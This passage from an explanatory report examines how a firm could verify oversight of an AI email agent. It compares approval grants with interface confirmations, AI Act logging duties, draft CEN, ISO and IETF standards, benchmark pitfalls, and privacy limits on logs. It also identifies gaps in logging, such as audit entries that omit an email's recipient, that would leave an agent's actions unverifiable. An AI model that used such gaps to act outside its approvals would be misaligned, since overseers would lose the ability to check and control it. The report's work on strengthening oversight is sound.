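| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Matching versions of the model, its tools and controls such as the approval step | Whether the model's documentation covers those controls |

Claims about evaluations need similar care. Zhao and other researchers built CatchBench, a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations for testing methods that detect excessive permissions. One set of rules scores an F1 of 0.654 across the whole benchmark, but flagging every configuration scores 0.601, so the rules add little overall.

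The overall score also hides large differences among the six sources of the configurations, with the rules' scores ranging from 0.411 to 0.961. On two sources, the rules do slightly worse than flagging everything. On another, a rule that uses only the order of the declarations gets a perfect score because of how the data was built. A buyer should therefore ask for results by source, a trivial baseline and the exact version tested.

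### What the AI Act and its logging standards require

A July 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's duties on logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14) to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. These duties may not apply to the imaginary email agent, since whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to.

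Two standards are meant to turn Article 12 into technical requirements. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, systems that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

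Neither standard was final in late September 2026. According to Zhao, ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was under approval. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page from Serbia's standards institute, lists the European draft's formal enquiry as running from May 28 to July 27.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of the European standard, requires systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, decides how much traceability the system's intended purpose calls for. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the logs must last long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also has a clause on the people involved in review for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces.

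An email can satisfy the draft's idea of traceability and still violate P-7. The draft's test is whether an authority or provider could use the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent that emails documents might be within its purpose when it sends them to a newspaper. The firm that uses the agent may also lack the logs needed to verify its own claim, because it promises its clients an approval but the provider chooses the level of traceability.

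The draft's vocabulary could also cause confusion. It defines integrity as "property of accuracy and completeness". A valid signature establishes neither, so a vendor whose logs have only passed a signature check should not say they have integrity in this sense. The draft's definition of an event is more helpful because it includes an expected change that does not happen. A gateway could therefore log "no matching grant" as a separate event.

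ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, bases the choice of logged events on risk. The technical documentation must explain and justify the selection criteria and specify any interaction with human controllers. The logging component may be part of the AI system or a separate external service, so either the agent's own harness or a mail gateway could do the logging. The final text may differ from this draft.

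A company could choose sensibly which events to log, log them automatically and still have no independent record of its agent's emails. Zhao found the same problem across the guidance available in September. The documents describe what a system should record or enable, but not which records would settle a particular claim.

Article 14 concerns what overseers understand, so even a complete set of grants would not settle a claim about it. Tests with planted errors would be better evidence of their understanding.

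### Confirmations, grants and the missing recipient

A draft from the internet standards community supports the email policy's distinction between a confirmation and a grant. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people from companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, describes how agents can use OAuth, a widely used system for giving software limited access to an account. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, known as AIMS, which is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

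Under the July version, a confirmation in an agent's own interface does not authorize anything by itself and must be tied to a grant that others can verify. For example, the authorization server can send a notification to the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses the request outside the agent's interface. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for this fits poorly when an agent needs approval mid-task, and that more design work may be needed.

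The draft also requires tamper-evident audit logs with a minimum set of contents:

- the agent and, if there is one, the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision on it
- the time and an identifier for linking related entries
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, with its cause

The list does not include the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. A log could meet the minimum with an entry showing that the server allowed Alvarez's agent to send an email on March 6, without showing where it went. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, does ask for such details in its 2026 list of risks for agents, according to Zhao. A firm that wants to support the email claim should record them whichever text it follows.

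Kasselman and colleagues also describe transaction tokens, which tie a request to details such as a payment amount as the request passes between a service's internal components. This prevents a component from reusing the token with a different amount. But the service obtains the transaction token after the agent has presented its access token, so the transaction token is not evidence that a person approved the amount.

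The draft requires policies to carry version numbers and be open to review, but it does not prescribe their format or content, and it sets no criteria for compliance. A company that adopted the draft in full would still have to write something like P-7 and decide what counts as a violation.

### Inattention and privacy

Requiring approval could make oversight worse if people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. Zhao answers that one approval can cover several actions. A person could approve sending eight named documents to the outside lawyer, and an auditor could still match each email to that approval.

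This shows that batch approval can be checked, but not that people read batches more carefully. Someone who approves eight documents at once may open only the first. P-7 limits how broad a batch can be because the grant has to contain each attachment's hash, so nobody can approve a document before it exists or approve "everything in the folder" without specifying its exact contents. This limit would be inconvenient if an agent writes a new report every hour, and the firm might be tempted to loosen the policy.

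Independent records also reduce privacy, so Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For P-7, the gateway needs to store only the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the sending program, not the message or the attachment itself.

Even this small record can reveal who received a document, because anyone with the gateway log and a copy of the document can hash the copy and look it up. That would help a firm trace a leak, but it would also let a curious employee trace a confidential complaint.

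Saving grants is also risky because someone who steals an access token may be able to use the permission. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an identifier or hash instead of the full token. A firm that wants signed grants as a backup for lost logs could archive them once they have expired and no longer give access.

Both logging drafts also recognize limits on what companies should store. ISO/IEC notes that logging adds cost and can slow a system, and it lets companies keep less for privacy reasons. But CEN's retention rule for irreversible harm could require a firm to keep some logs for years. The firm would have to decide in advance which fields to keep that long, because it cannot recover a deleted record of an email's recipient when a client questions the email years later.
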